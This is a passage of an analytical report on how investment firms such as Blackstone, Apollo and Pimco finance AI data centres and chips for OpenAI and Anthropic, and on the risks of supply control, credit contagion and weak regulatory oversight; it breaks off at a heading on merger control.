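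Blackstone's private equity business has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, Quartz reported in July 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. The current size of each stake is undisclosed. In one known purchase, Blackstone put $200 million into Anthropic early in 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to 金融界's *黑石被曝投资Anthropic次级债90亿美元，票息10%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That would buy about 0.06% of the company. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Blackstone and Brookfield among the significant investors in a later round but does not give the amount each invested.

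Blackstone has far more money at stake as a lender. In October, its funds committed $9 billion to a $60 billion debt financing known as Project North Star. The $9 billion is half of an $18 billion subordinated loan, which is repaid only after the other $42 billion. The loan pays 10% interest, and fees and a discount on the purchase price raise the return further.

Anthropic is probably not the legal borrower, though headlines described the financing as lending to Anthropic. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing* reports that Anthropic's lease payments over five years would back the debt. As in the June deal, the borrower appears to be a special-purpose vehicle that owes the debt to Blackstone's funds and leases the TPUs to Anthropic, but neither account names the vehicle.

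Blackstone is still exposed to Anthropic, because the vehicle cannot pay its lenders for long if the rent stops. The subordinated lenders would lose money first. If the lenders took over the chips and recovered $48 billion, the senior lenders would get their $42 billion back, leaving only $6 billion to repay the $18 billion subordinated loan. Blackstone's funds would get back $3 billion of their $9 billion.

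### What the double role could change

A lender might accept a lower interest rate if cheaper borrowing helps a company it partly owns, but the amounts make this unlikely for Blackstone. An extra percentage point of interest on the subordinated loan would initially raise Anthropic's rent by about $180 million a year and bring Blackstone's funds $90 million. Blackstone's share of that increase, through the stock it bought for $200 million, would be only about $100,000. Even if its total stake were 20 times larger, Blackstone would gain far more as a lender than it would lose as a shareholder.

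The balance could be different if Anthropic fell behind on its rent, because a shareholder would want Anthropic to keep the chips, whereas a lender with no shares might want to lease them to someone else. But Blackstone's shares would only add to a reason it already has to be patient. Its loan ranks behind those of the senior lenders, so a quick sale could repay them in full and wipe out most of what Blackstone is owed.

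Blackstone could also try to link its deals, for instance by asking for shares in a funding round in return for a loan. It bought Anthropic shares before each of the two chip financings, but that timing is equally consistent with linked deals and with a firm investing in nearly every part of the AI industry. Owning shares was evidently not a condition of lending, since Apollo led the June loan and, according to Converge Digest, concentrates on property and credit rather than stakes in AI developers.

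The interest rate on North Star was 10%, up from the 8.5% that investors accepted four months earlier on about $4.4 billion of debt for Project Big Sky, another Anthropic financing. The increase hardly looks like a favour to Anthropic, in which Blackstone holds shares, but it does not prove that Blackstone exploited its position. 金融界 links the higher rate to investors' growing wariness of AI companies' heavy need for financing, and the two loans may carry different risks.

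Anthropic's credit rating gives private lenders some bargaining power. KBRA rated it BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), and many bond funds cannot buy debt with that rating. But Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It cannot spend that money freely, because $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations fall due in the year from October 2026, though it could cover Blackstone's $9 billion itself if the terms became bad enough. A smaller developer without such a reserve would find it harder to refuse the same lender's terms.

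## Whether a few firms could restrict the supply of compute

Blackstone's links with rival developers would matter most if it could decide how much compute each of them gets. The claim that a few investment firms have that kind of power rests on four premises:

1. AI developers need capacity that they do not own.
2. A few investment firms own or finance much of that capacity.
3. Those firms could withhold it or attach conditions to it.
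4. Developers could not replace it quickly enough.

All four conditions have to be true of the same capacity at the same time. For example, a landlord may own a building that would take years to replace but have no right to remove the tenant. A lender may be free to refuse to fund a new site, but a competitor may fund it instead.

### Who owns what developers rent

Anthropic owns almost none of its compute and could not quickly replace what it rents with sites of its own. If it spent its entire $131 billion on them, at $55 billion a gigawatt, it would get about 2.4 gigawatts, compared with the 15 gigawatts it has contracted.

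The hyperscalers are also renting more, as their spending outgrows their cash flow. OpenAI and Anthropic need to rent, but much of what they rent belongs to technology companies rather than investment firms. Amazon owns the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses, for example, and Oracle supplies the chips at most of OpenAI's Stargate sites.

Investment firms control about half the working capacity of the largest American companies that rent out data centre buildings, and a few of these firms dominate the biggest private chip loans. Their role in chips is still growing. In *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips*, Campbell presents SpaceX's plan to lease $40 billion of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as a sign that Apollo has become a major player. Those chips would equip about one gigawatt of capacity, several times what xAI leases from the Valor fund.

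These amounts are small compared with the forecast cost of the whole buildout. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American AI data centres will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, about a third of it for property and power and the rest for computing equipment. The $160 billion of projects that Blackstone hopes for would be less than 5% of the spending on property and power, even if all of them were American. The $500 billion that Nvidia's six partners hope to raise would be about 7% of the spending on equipment. But the estimate assumes that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. If developers spent only a quarter as much and the firms still carried out their plans, Blackstone's share would be about 19% and the six partners' share about 29%.

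### Whether withholding capacity would pay

A landlord that leaves a finished building empty loses all the rent from it. It comes out ahead only if the shortage raises the rent on its other buildings by more than that, and if it has a small share of the market, most of the benefit goes to its competitors. For a small cut in supply, withholding is profitable if:

- rise in rents for each 1% cut in supply > share of a building's value given up ÷ firm's share of the market

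An owner that closes a finished building gives up 100% of its value, while an owner that decides not to build a new one gives up only the expected profit. In the earlier example, that profit was $385 million, or 28% of the building's $1,385 million value. The table uses the firms' shares of the combined capacity of the 20 largest American owners that rent out buildings.

| Who withholds | Market share | Rent rise needed to close finished space | Rent rise needed to skip new space |
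|---|---|---|---|
| QTS | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| DigitalBridge's three companies | 16% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| All ten companies that investment firms control | 54% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Closing finished space would raise QTS's profits only if a 1% cut in supply raised rents by more than 10%. The real threshold is higher, because leases of 15 to 20 years fix most existing rents and competitors would respond by building more. Holding back new construction costs an owner less than closing finished space, and ten companies might well profit from doing so together, but American antitrust law forbids such a cartel.

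An owner might have motives other than earning rent, such as favouring a developer in which it holds shares. SoftBank has the clearest such motive, since it owns DigitalBridge and a large stake in OpenAI.

### Running halls after a firm fails

A firm could also cut supply without intending to. Suppose Blackstone paid out no more money, signed nothing and managed nothing from tomorrow, while every other firm carried on as before. The effect on each data hall (a room of racks inside a data centre) would depend on whether the hall was running, under construction or only planned.

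Data halls already in operation would probably keep running at first, since QTS has its own staff and collects rent from its tenants. The risk would come later, if the company that owns a building went bankrupt or lost the building to its lenders.

American law lets a bankrupt landlord stop performing a lease, but section 365(h) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the tenant stay for the rest of the term, including any renewals the lease allows. The landlord can still stop providing services, and the tenant may then deduct its losses from the rent. A deduction is little help in a data centre, where dense racks must shut down soon after they lose cooling. A careful tenant therefore negotiates the right to run the power and cooling equipment itself.

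Foreclosure, in which a lender takes the building and sells it, can end a lease that ranks behind the mortgage. Large tenants guard against this with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises that it or whoever buys the building from it will honour the lease as long as the tenant meets its obligations. In return, the tenant agrees to accept the new owner as its landlord. A tenant could still lose its lease if the landlord goes bankrupt, because some American courts have let a bankrupt owner sell property free of a lease when the tenant did not object in time.

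Lenders usually want the tenant to stay too, because rent repays the loan. Their right to step in often comes from a direct agreement with the tenant. Under this agreement, the tenant must tell the lender if the landlord defaults and give it time to act before ending the lease. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that lenders also need access to the software and data, and enough cash to cover downtime.

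The statute gives less protection to companies that lease chips, because section 365(h) covers only land and buildings. But in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that when a bankrupt company rejects a contract, it breaches the contract but does not cancel rights it has already granted. The court gave the example of a law firm that could keep using a leased photocopier if it kept paying. Anthropic could make the same argument about its TPUs, though it would also want a non-disturbance promise from the chip lenders.

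A customer that buys computing as a service has the weakest position, because it has no lease on the building or the machines. OpenAI gets its Stargate computing from Oracle at most sites, so Oracle holds the right to occupy those buildings. An Oracle bankruptcy would therefore threaten OpenAI's access to data halls already in operation much more than a Blackstone bankruptcy would.

### Halls under construction and planned halls

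If an investor fails during construction, the effect depends on how much it has already paid, because the project needs money every month. Lenders pay out a construction loan in stages, so an early failure leaves most of the money unpaid. If Ares's funds had failed just after their first payment to Vantage, nearly $1.3 billion would have remained unpaid. Bond buyers normally pay the full amount when the sale closes, and the project draws on the cash as it builds. They cannot withdraw the money later, but the project pays interest on cash it has not yet spent.

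A data centre's lenders and tenant have strong reasons to fill a gap in its construction funding. An unfinished building is poor collateral for the lenders, and the tenant may already have ordered chips. According to Private Equity Stakeholder Project, Gordon Bell of the consultancy EY-Parthenon told S&P that construction delays increasingly leave chips switched off past their planned start. The servers and networking at a fully equipped gigawatt site cost about $9.4 billion a year to own, so four idle months would cost about $3.1 billion. A tenant with cash might therefore prefer to pay the builders itself.

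Planned halls have no such protection, because Blackstone can refuse a project for any reason before it signs a contract, and the developer has no claim against it. Starting again elsewhere would be slow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* finds that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and developers have to look for land, permits and power before that.

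If a firm failed, the land and grid connection would still exist, and its creditors or fund investors would want to sell them to another developer. Developers would therefore not usually have to start again, so the time needed to replace the financier matters more than the time needed to build a new site.

### Saline Township

A project in Michigan gives some idea of how long that takes. Related Digital, the data-centre arm of the New York property company Related, planned a campus of more than a gigawatt on 250 acres in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. Oracle was to be the tenant and OpenAI the user. The township's board and planning commission rejected the project in September 2025. Related Digital sued, and the township settled. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reports that Blackstone had paused its talks about investing until Related Digital and the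 township reached an agreement.

In mid-December the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back the project, then priced at $10 billion. Blue Owl had been the main backer of Oracle's largest American data centres. *Oracle Faces Funding Setback as Blue Owl Backs Away* lists the reported reasons: Oracle's growing debts, the proposed repayment terms and the risk that local politics would delay construction.

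Oracle and Related Digital disputed this account, according to *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (Carmody, 2025). Oracle said that Related Digital had chosen the best of several competing investors, and that it was not Blue Owl. Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false". Whether Blue Owl withdrew or lost to another investor, Blackstone's earlier talks show that Related Digital had another potential investor before the news broke.

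Debt was harder to find than equity. Bank of America was trying to raise $14 billion, but analysts at TD Cowen wrote in January 2026 that projects with Oracle as tenant were struggling to get loans. Some were paying up to 4.5 percentage points more than usual. Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reports that Blackstone considered lending to the project as well, while other investors balked at the risks. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* reports that Pimco eventually became involved because American banks had pulled back. It adds that a significant share of the $553 billion in future revenue that Oracle had under contract depends on OpenAI.

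Related Digital and Blackstone announced the financing on 24 April 2026, and it closed six days later, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), Related Digital's law firm. The terms had changed considerably.

| Term | Earlier plan | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone's equity | about $4 billion under consideration | about $2 billion, a majority of the equity |
| Debt | construction loan, with shorter-term and cheaper debt preferred | $14 billion of bonds at 7.5%, due 2045 |
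| Main lender | Bank of America to arrange | Pimco, with about $10 billion of the bonds |
| Oracle's rent | lenders doubted that the lease guaranteed enough | lenders demanded payment even for unused capacity |

The bond details come from The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). Interest on $14 billion at 7.5% is $1.05 billion a year, about $126 million more than at the 6.6% rate on Hyperion's bonds. But CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal* reports that the bonds later fell to 95 cents on the dollar. Pimco's bonds had been priced at 98.75 cents, so it had a paper loss of about $375 million.

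The search for money lasted a little over four months after the Financial Times report, but it did not visibly delay construction. In December, Related Digital had promised to begin full construction in the first quarter of 2026. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* confirms that work started that quarter, before the financing closed, and that completion was due in the fourth quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects 988 megawatts of computing equipment there a year after that. The project's price rose from $10 billion to $16 billion, but this increase does not measure the damage, because Bank of America was already trying to raise $14 billion of debt in January.

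Saline Township shows that another firm can replace a large investor, at a price, while credit is still available. But few investors can buy $10 billion of a single project's bonds. Pimco, the lender, put in about five times as much as Blackstone, the new majority owner, and used its position to insist on long-dated bonds and on protection in case the lease ended early. Pimco therefore had more influence over the terms than Blackstone did.

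The reported conditions all concern repayment. They do not let Pimco choose which models OpenAI runs or give the data halls to a rival. The move from a construction loan to bonds may even have made the project safer for OpenAI, because the campus no longer depends on a bank's willingness to keep lending.

This was a fairly mild test, because only one project was in trouble and several healthy firms were looking for investments. The case also shows how much influence people outside finance can have. The township stopped the project for a time, and in April Michigan's attorney general appealed against the approval of its power contracts. If the appeal succeeds, the state commission may have to hold a full hearing on contracts that investors have already relied on.

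### Whether money is now scarcer than power

Executives of Apollo and Blue Owl reportedly told a UBS conference around 1 December 2026 that capital now limits construction more than the supply of powered buildings does. If they are right, investment firms have gained bargaining power since the Saline Township deal, because they control the scarcer resource. But both firms earn fees for supplying capital, so they benefit from telling investors that capital is scarce.

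Apollo had already made a similar argument in March, when it wrote that balance sheet capacity, or how much companies can borrow and invest, was "becoming a gating factor" for companies from hyperscalers to model developers (Apollo, 2026). In June, however, Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) emphasised scarce chips, rising memory prices, sold-out chip factories and a lack of power infrastructure. Reporting from outside the industry better supports the December claim. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) found in October that fear and exasperation were growing among the lenders financing the boom.

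OpenAI's unfinished sites, however, suggest that power is still a serious limit. Vantage's campus in Wisconsin may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because a regulator has not approved the power lines and equipment it needs, according to *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis research that the New Mexico campus could be a year or two late because of problems supplying gas to its fuel cells. These two sites account for about 3.5 of the 9.6 gigawatts planned at OpenAI's seven Stargate sites. More lending alone would not get the power lines approved or supply the gas.

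Shortages of power and capital probably affect different projects. A power shortage delays sites that already have a developer and a tenant, while a capital shortage keeps newer projects from starting. Scarce capital would hurt developers with weak credit first, because lenders can choose projects with safer tenants.

### Investment firms compared with other bottlenecks

Controlling a bottleneck gives a supplier power when its customers have few alternatives and replacing the supplier takes a long time. By that standard, investment firms are not the most powerful suppliers in the industry.

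| Supplier | Developers most exposed | Alternatives | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firms | OpenAI and Anthropic | other funds, banks, bond buyers, technology companies | months while credit is available |
| Hyperscalers and Oracle | OpenAI and Anthropic | other clouds, if they have room | 1 to 3.6 years for a new gigawatt site |
| Nvidia | most developers, Google least | TPUs and other chips, also scarce | a year or more for large orders |
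| TSMC | all five | very few factories for the most advanced chips | several years |

The replacement times for Nvidia and TSMC are rough judgements. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so switching between these designers would not protect buyers from a failure at TSMC's factories. No other company could quickly replace TSMC's output.

Nvidia has also obtained conditions that go further than Pimco's, because they limit OpenAI's choice of chips. OpenAI has promised to use only Nvidia's equipment at its Ohio campus.

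Unlike most landlords, hyperscalers have a motive to withhold computing capacity, because they can use it themselves. Blackstone earns nothing from an empty building, whereas Google could use spare TPUs to train its own models and compete with Anthropic. Contracts limit such withholding, but only until they expire. Local governments can also restrict supply, because they can stop a project without owning any of it. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, the Ohio town that is to host a small Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

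### Whether outside capital spreads control

Without investment firms, few companies other than the hyperscalers could pay for a gigawatt campus. Related Digital launched in March 2025 and had not yet delivered its first project, a 64-megawatt expansion in Ontario, when it secured $16 billion for Saline Township. Outside lenders also helped Anthropic lease its own chips instead of renting all its computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. In that sense outside capital spreads control, because an AI developer with several possible landlords and lenders depends less on any one competitor.

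Nvidia's partners want to turn compute into an investable asset class for global capital (Lindholm, 2026, *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn*). More investors would then share the profits and losses, but the firms managing their money would still choose the deals.

The benefits also go mainly to developers with strong partners. Related Digital could borrow despite its short record because Oracle had promised to pay the rent, and Anthropic's first big chip financing relied on Broadcom's promise to the lenders. A new AI developer without such a partner may get no offers, even if many firms are willing to lend. Geography may also limit access. Gul contrasts Europe's savings and China's state with America's "financial plumbing", meaning the institutions that turn savings into investments on this scale. European pension funds may therefore pay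 for compute that American companies control.

Outside capital has so far made OpenAI and Anthropic less dependent on the hyperscalers, but it has done much less for smaller developers. It has also put more companies between a developer and its compute. At the Saline Township data centre, OpenAI depends on Oracle's contract, a building that Related Digital and Blackstone own, and Pimco's bonds. Any of these partners could have delayed the project before the financing closed, but once the data centre is running, Oracle will have far more control over OpenAI's access than Blackstone or Pimco.

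## How financial losses could spread and halt construction

A fall in demand for AI would be a harder test than Saline Township, because it could hurt the tenants, their lenders and any replacement lenders at once.

### One risk in several funds

Investments have correlated risk when they tend to lose value together. A data-centre building, a loan secured by chips and shares in an AI developer have different contracts and often different managers, but all three depend on customers paying for AI. Suppose five investments each have a one-in-ten chance of a large loss. The chance that all five suffer one is one in 100,000 if the risks are independent, but close to one in ten if the same cause drives them all.

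Pension funds usually spread their money by type of fund, but this offers little protection when several types hold data centres. Of the $122 billion in data-centre holdings that MSCI counted, infrastructure and property funds held 60%, and buyout, growth and venture funds held 36%. The table shows how the exposure could add up at a hypothetical $100 billion pension fund. The percentages for private funds are assumptions. The percentage for listed shares follows from the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, which estimates that the S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's shares and AI companies about half of the S&P 500.

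| Investment | Amount | Share that depends on AI | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure funds | $10 billion | 30% | $3 billion |
| Property funds | $10 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion |
| Private equity funds | $15 billion | 10% | $1.5 billion |
| Private credit funds | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| Listed shares | $40 billion | 25% | $10 billion |
| Government bonds | $15 billion | none | nil |
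| Total | $100 billion | 19% | $19 billion |

More than half of the exposure comes from ordinary shares, which the fund may hold simply because it tracks an index. If all its AI-dependent holdings lost 40% of their value, the fund would lose $7.6 billion. That would be painful, but a pension fund can usually absorb such a loss because it pays benefits over decades.

An insurer has less room for losses. Apollo owns the insurer Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. Both insurers sell annuities, which turn customers' savings into a later income, and their parent firms invest much of the money. An insurer with $100 billion of assets might have $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If it held $10 billion of AI debt and lost a fifth of that, the $2 billion loss would use up a quarter of its capital. It would probably stop buying data-centre debt long before it neared failure.

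Neither Apollo nor KKR appears to publish a total for its insurer's AI debt, so outsiders cannot tell how close this example is to reality. In one known link, insurance accounts managed by KKR helped buy the 49% stake in Williams's gas projects. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 review found that borrowing relative to capital at the largest life insurers remained historically high, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary. However, annuity customers normally pay a penalty for leaving early, so an insurer is less likely than a bank to have to sell assets quickly.

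### From a missed target to a stalled site

A loss can pass through several companies before it stops construction. The $1 billion building from the earlier examples has $90 million of yearly income and a $900 million interest-only loan at 7.75%. Its tenant is now a neocloud whose main customer is an AI developer.

| Step | Effect in the example | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer misses its revenue target | it wants less computing from the neocloud | minimum payments in the contract; the developer's cash |
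| The neocloud renegotiates its lease | income falls to $72 million, just above the $70 million of interest | a lease with no right to terminate; a backstop |
| The lender marks down its collateral | buyers want a yield of 8%, so the building's value falls from $1,385 million to $900 million | loan terms that let the owner carry on while it pays interest |
| Refinancing fails | a new lender offers 65% of the value, or $585 million, leaving a gap of $315 million | an extension; new equity; several years left on the loan |
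| Investors in the lender's fund ask for their money back | the fund needs cash | limits on withdrawals; cash and credit lines |
| New projects stop | the fund keeps its cash and makes no new loans | other lenders; hyperscalers' own money |

Income falls by 20% but the building's value falls by 35%, because buyers also demand a higher yield. The owner can still pay interest, and nothing forces a sale until the loan comes due. Six years may be long enough for the owner to recover, but an owner whose loan is due in six months needs $315 million by then.

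The lease is the best place to stop losses from spreading. A hyperscaler with a 15-year lease it cannot end early must pay rent whether or not its AI products sell. A neocloud may be unable to pay regardless of its lease terms, so the losses are most likely to start with weaker tenants.

Lenders can also halt construction without having lost any money, simply by growing warier, as many did in the summer of 2026.

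### Loans due between 2027 and 2029

Many loans come due between 2027 and 2029, which makes the construction delays that Moody's warned of in October more serious. If a site opens a year late and its construction loan comes due before then, the owner has to seek a new loan before the site has earned any rent. Moody's also identified business ties among the companies as a risk, according to EconoTimes.

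Data-centre owners will compete with other borrowers for the same money. S&P Global Ratings' *Private Credit, Tech Issuance fuelled by AI, and Increasing Leverage* (2026) projects that $215 billion of American debt rated B- or lower, well into junk territory, will come due in 2028, up from $56.6 billion in 2026. Moody's tracks loans to 607 companies without public ratings and put their default rate at 5.8% for the year to June 2026, according to Caixin's *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026).

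These borrowers come from across the economy, so their defaults provide little direct evidence about data centres. But a private lender that takes losses on them has less to lend to anyone. However, Moody's notes that AI deals often have investment-grade counterparties, long contracts or guarantees from large technology companies. A lender short of money might therefore favour these deals.

In December, S&P expected lenders to become more selective in 2027 but thought they were unlikely to stop lending entirely, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). Weaker borrowers would pay more and lose access to credit sooner, so tighter lending would stop a neocloud from building its next site well before it stopped Amazon.

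### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Some private credit funds have already been through the fifth step in the table. Two Blue Owl funds that sell shares to individual investors received very large withdrawal requests in 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Blue Owl Credit Income | Blue Owl Technology Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Second | $3.6 billion, 18.8% of shares | $1.1 billion, 38.1% of shares | $4.7 billion |
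| Third | about $3.1 billion, 16.8% of shares | $1.1 billion, 39% of shares | $4.2 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from 杨's *私募信贷赎回潮未退！Blue Owl再遭巨额赎回，连续两个季度限制提款*, and the third-quarter figures from 金融界's *Blue Owl旗下两只非交易私募信贷基金三季度赎回请求降至42亿美元，美国私募信贷市场整体呈向好迹象* (2026). Both funds capped withdrawals at 5% of their shares in each of the first two quarters. Under that cap, an investor who asked the larger fund for $100,000 in the second quarter would have received about $27,000.

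The limit worked as intended. Blue Owl said the larger fund had not needed to sell any private loans to pay investors. At the end of May the fund had $11.6 billion in cash and available borrowing, and 5% of its shares was worth a little under $1 billion. It could have paid out at the limit for about three years, though it may have promised some of that money to borrowers. Most third-quarter requests were repeats from investors still waiting to be paid in full, so the percentages overstate how many new investors wanted to leave.

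Containing the withdrawals still reduces the money available for construction, because a fund cannot make new loans with money it sets aside for departing investors. 金融界 reports that analysts at Evercore, an investment bank, see weak sales of new shares as the continuing problem for such funds. Weak sales could limit lending even after the withdrawals end.

These requests are poor evidence that investors have turned against data centres. The two funds mainly lend to companies, and investors were worried about the funds' loans to software makers, which AI might put out of business. A lender that also holds data centre loans is partly hedged, because those loans would suffer if AI disappoints, whereas the software loans would suffer if it succeeds. But data centres that rely on such a lender can also lose funding because of losses on loans unrelated to demand for compute.

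杨 reports that Apollo, Ares, BlackRock and Blackstone also limited withdrawals from private credit funds for two quarters in a row, and The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks* adds KKR to the list. The pressure has varied between funds. At an $18.2 billion Goldman Sachs fund, third-quarter withdrawal requests fell to 2% of shares, and investors put in about $400 million.

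### What the financial authorities found

In April 2026 the IMF expected the trouble in private credit to have a "contained systemic impact". Its *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) ranked private credit among weaknesses that were growing but might be less urgent than government debt. In later reports the authorities are more worried about AI, largely because borrowing has grown so quickly. In July the Bank of England cited an OECD estimate that AI's share of private credit financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

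The Bank of England also modelled a global correction in AI share prices. In this scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay above government rates rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output ends up 2.2% lower. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of that loss, and the fall in shares causes 36%. The shock is milder than those in earlier stress tests that British banks passed.

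That result concerns banks, and a developer would fare worse. In the earlier example, a new building with a 15-year hyperscaler lease could support a loan of $626 million at 7.75%. If the interest rate rose by the scenario's 3.5 points, the building could support only $511 million. The developer would then need $489 million of equity instead of $374 million, for the same tenant and rent. Lower government rates might offset part of the increase. The British banking system could therefore withstand such a shock while many planned data centres lost their funding.

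By November, a fall in AI companies' shares had partly tested how losses could spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reports that companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and then recovered some of it. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers between markets were limited and that the British financial system was resilient. The Bank also called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress had become more likely to spread.

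The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that this figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and is not an estimate of losses. The Federal Reserve's figures are roughly similar, though they cover a somewhat different group of companies. Seven technology companies had more than $800 billion of ordinary debt and roughly $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and other commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

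Lichtenberg notes that the seven companies' commitments have grown faster than their debt. The guarantees deserve the most attention because they are supposed to contain losses at the second step of the chain. A hyperscaler can easily pay for one failed neocloud, but if ten failed together, its own AI revenue would probably be disappointing too.

### When the chip maker finances its customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $3 billion and buys $4 billion of chips. The chip maker reports $4 billion of sales, which other investors may see as evidence of strong demand. The neocloud can repay everyone if it finds enough paying customers. Otherwise, the chip maker loses its investment and its next order, and it may also have to pay the lenders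 if it guaranteed the loans.

Telephone companies have been through this. In the late 1990s Lucent, a large American maker of telecoms equipment, lent its customers money to buy its products. In 2001 it refused to lend more to Winstar, a young telecoms company, which filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) interprets Nvidia's August plan as a sign that Nvidia will finance only so much of the boom alone. Defenders of the plan say it makes the financing less circular. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley argued that outside investors would supply most of the capital and Nvidia would take only a limited part (Roytburg, *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, 2026).

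Lenders later demanded larger guarantees and stronger customers, which supports Moore because it suggests they were not taking Nvidia's word for what its chips would be worth. But if Nvidia gave them those guarantees, they would have less reason to examine the borrower, and Nvidia would take back more of the risk.

Six lenders may each independently make a sensible loan to a different neocloud and still all lose money if demand for AI falls. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, said he was more nervous about this plan than about hyperscalers spending their own cash, because it draws on savings that are meant to be safe. Outside lenders reduce Nvidia's share of a loss and pass much of the rest to the pension funds and insurers described above.

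### Lost money and lost compute

Investors can lose nearly everything on a data centre that keeps running. Most of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site goes towards recovering its purchase price, and electricity adds little. Someone who buys the site cheaply out of bankruptcy does not need to recover what the previous owner paid, and will keep the chips running as long as customers cover electricity, staff and repairs. Customers could cover those costs by paying a small fraction of the original price.

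Much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s survived in this way. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt, but its international network kept carrying traffic, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. Williams, the pipeline company that now builds gas plants for data centres, spun off a fibre business in 2001. That business went bankrupt the following year, and its network also stayed in service. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) makes the wider point that internet infrastructure became central to the economy even though many internet companies had been badly overvalued.

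The Federal Reserve thinks the pace of investment in data centres may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. It adds that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. The telecoms companies that failed had much weaker finances.

Chips would be less useful to later owners than fibre-optic cable was. Cable in the ground lasts for decades, and its owners could increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. At a $55 billion AI site, only the land, building and power equipment, about $16 billion of the total, are similarly long-lasting. If a dispute among creditors kept the site switched off for three years, the $39 billion of computing equipment would be worth between $8 billion and $20 billion at the rates of decline used earlier. Even the building may age faster than fibre did. The Bank of England warns that a data centre can become outdated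 if it cannot support the latest chips.

A short halt in construction would nevertheless remove little of the compute already in use, because most of the installed chips are fairly new. Developers would mainly lose capacity they have been promised. Anthropic has contracted more than ten times the capacity it had at the end of 2025, so a halt would threaten its growth far more than its existing service. If the halt lasted five years or more, developers would also start to run short of up-to-date chips, a problem that fibre owners never had.

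AI developers would face a shortage of computing capacity only if credit became hard to get while demand stayed strong, for example because private lenders had lost money on software loans or interest rates had jumped. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have customers they could not serve, while hyperscalers with their own cash would keep building. If customers instead stopped paying for AI, failed companies would leave chips behind and the survivors could rent them cheaply, much as internet companies once bought cheap capacity on bankrupt networks.

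A bust could also leave capacity with fewer owners. Level 3, a telecoms company that survived the crash, bought the former Williams network in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011. The most likely buyers of failed data centres are hyperscalers with strong credit and investment firms with uncommitted capital.

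## What governments can see and control

A firm that wanted to buy up failed data centres would have to satisfy the antitrust authorities. Their job is to protect competition, so they would not normally ask whether the buyer's lenders could survive a loss, which foreign states had invested in its funds, or what AI models its tenants were training. Other agencies deal with the first two questions, but hardly anyone has the power to ask the third.

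| Concern | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission | Competition and Markets Authority | European Commission |
| Financial stability | Federal Reserve, Financial Stability Oversight Council, state insurance regulators | Bank of England | European Central Bank, European Systemic Risk Board |
| National security | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Cabinet Office | national governments, with advice from the Commission |
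| How developers use compute | no single authority; the Commerce Department has some powers | no single authority | the Commission's AI Office, through model developers |

### Merger control

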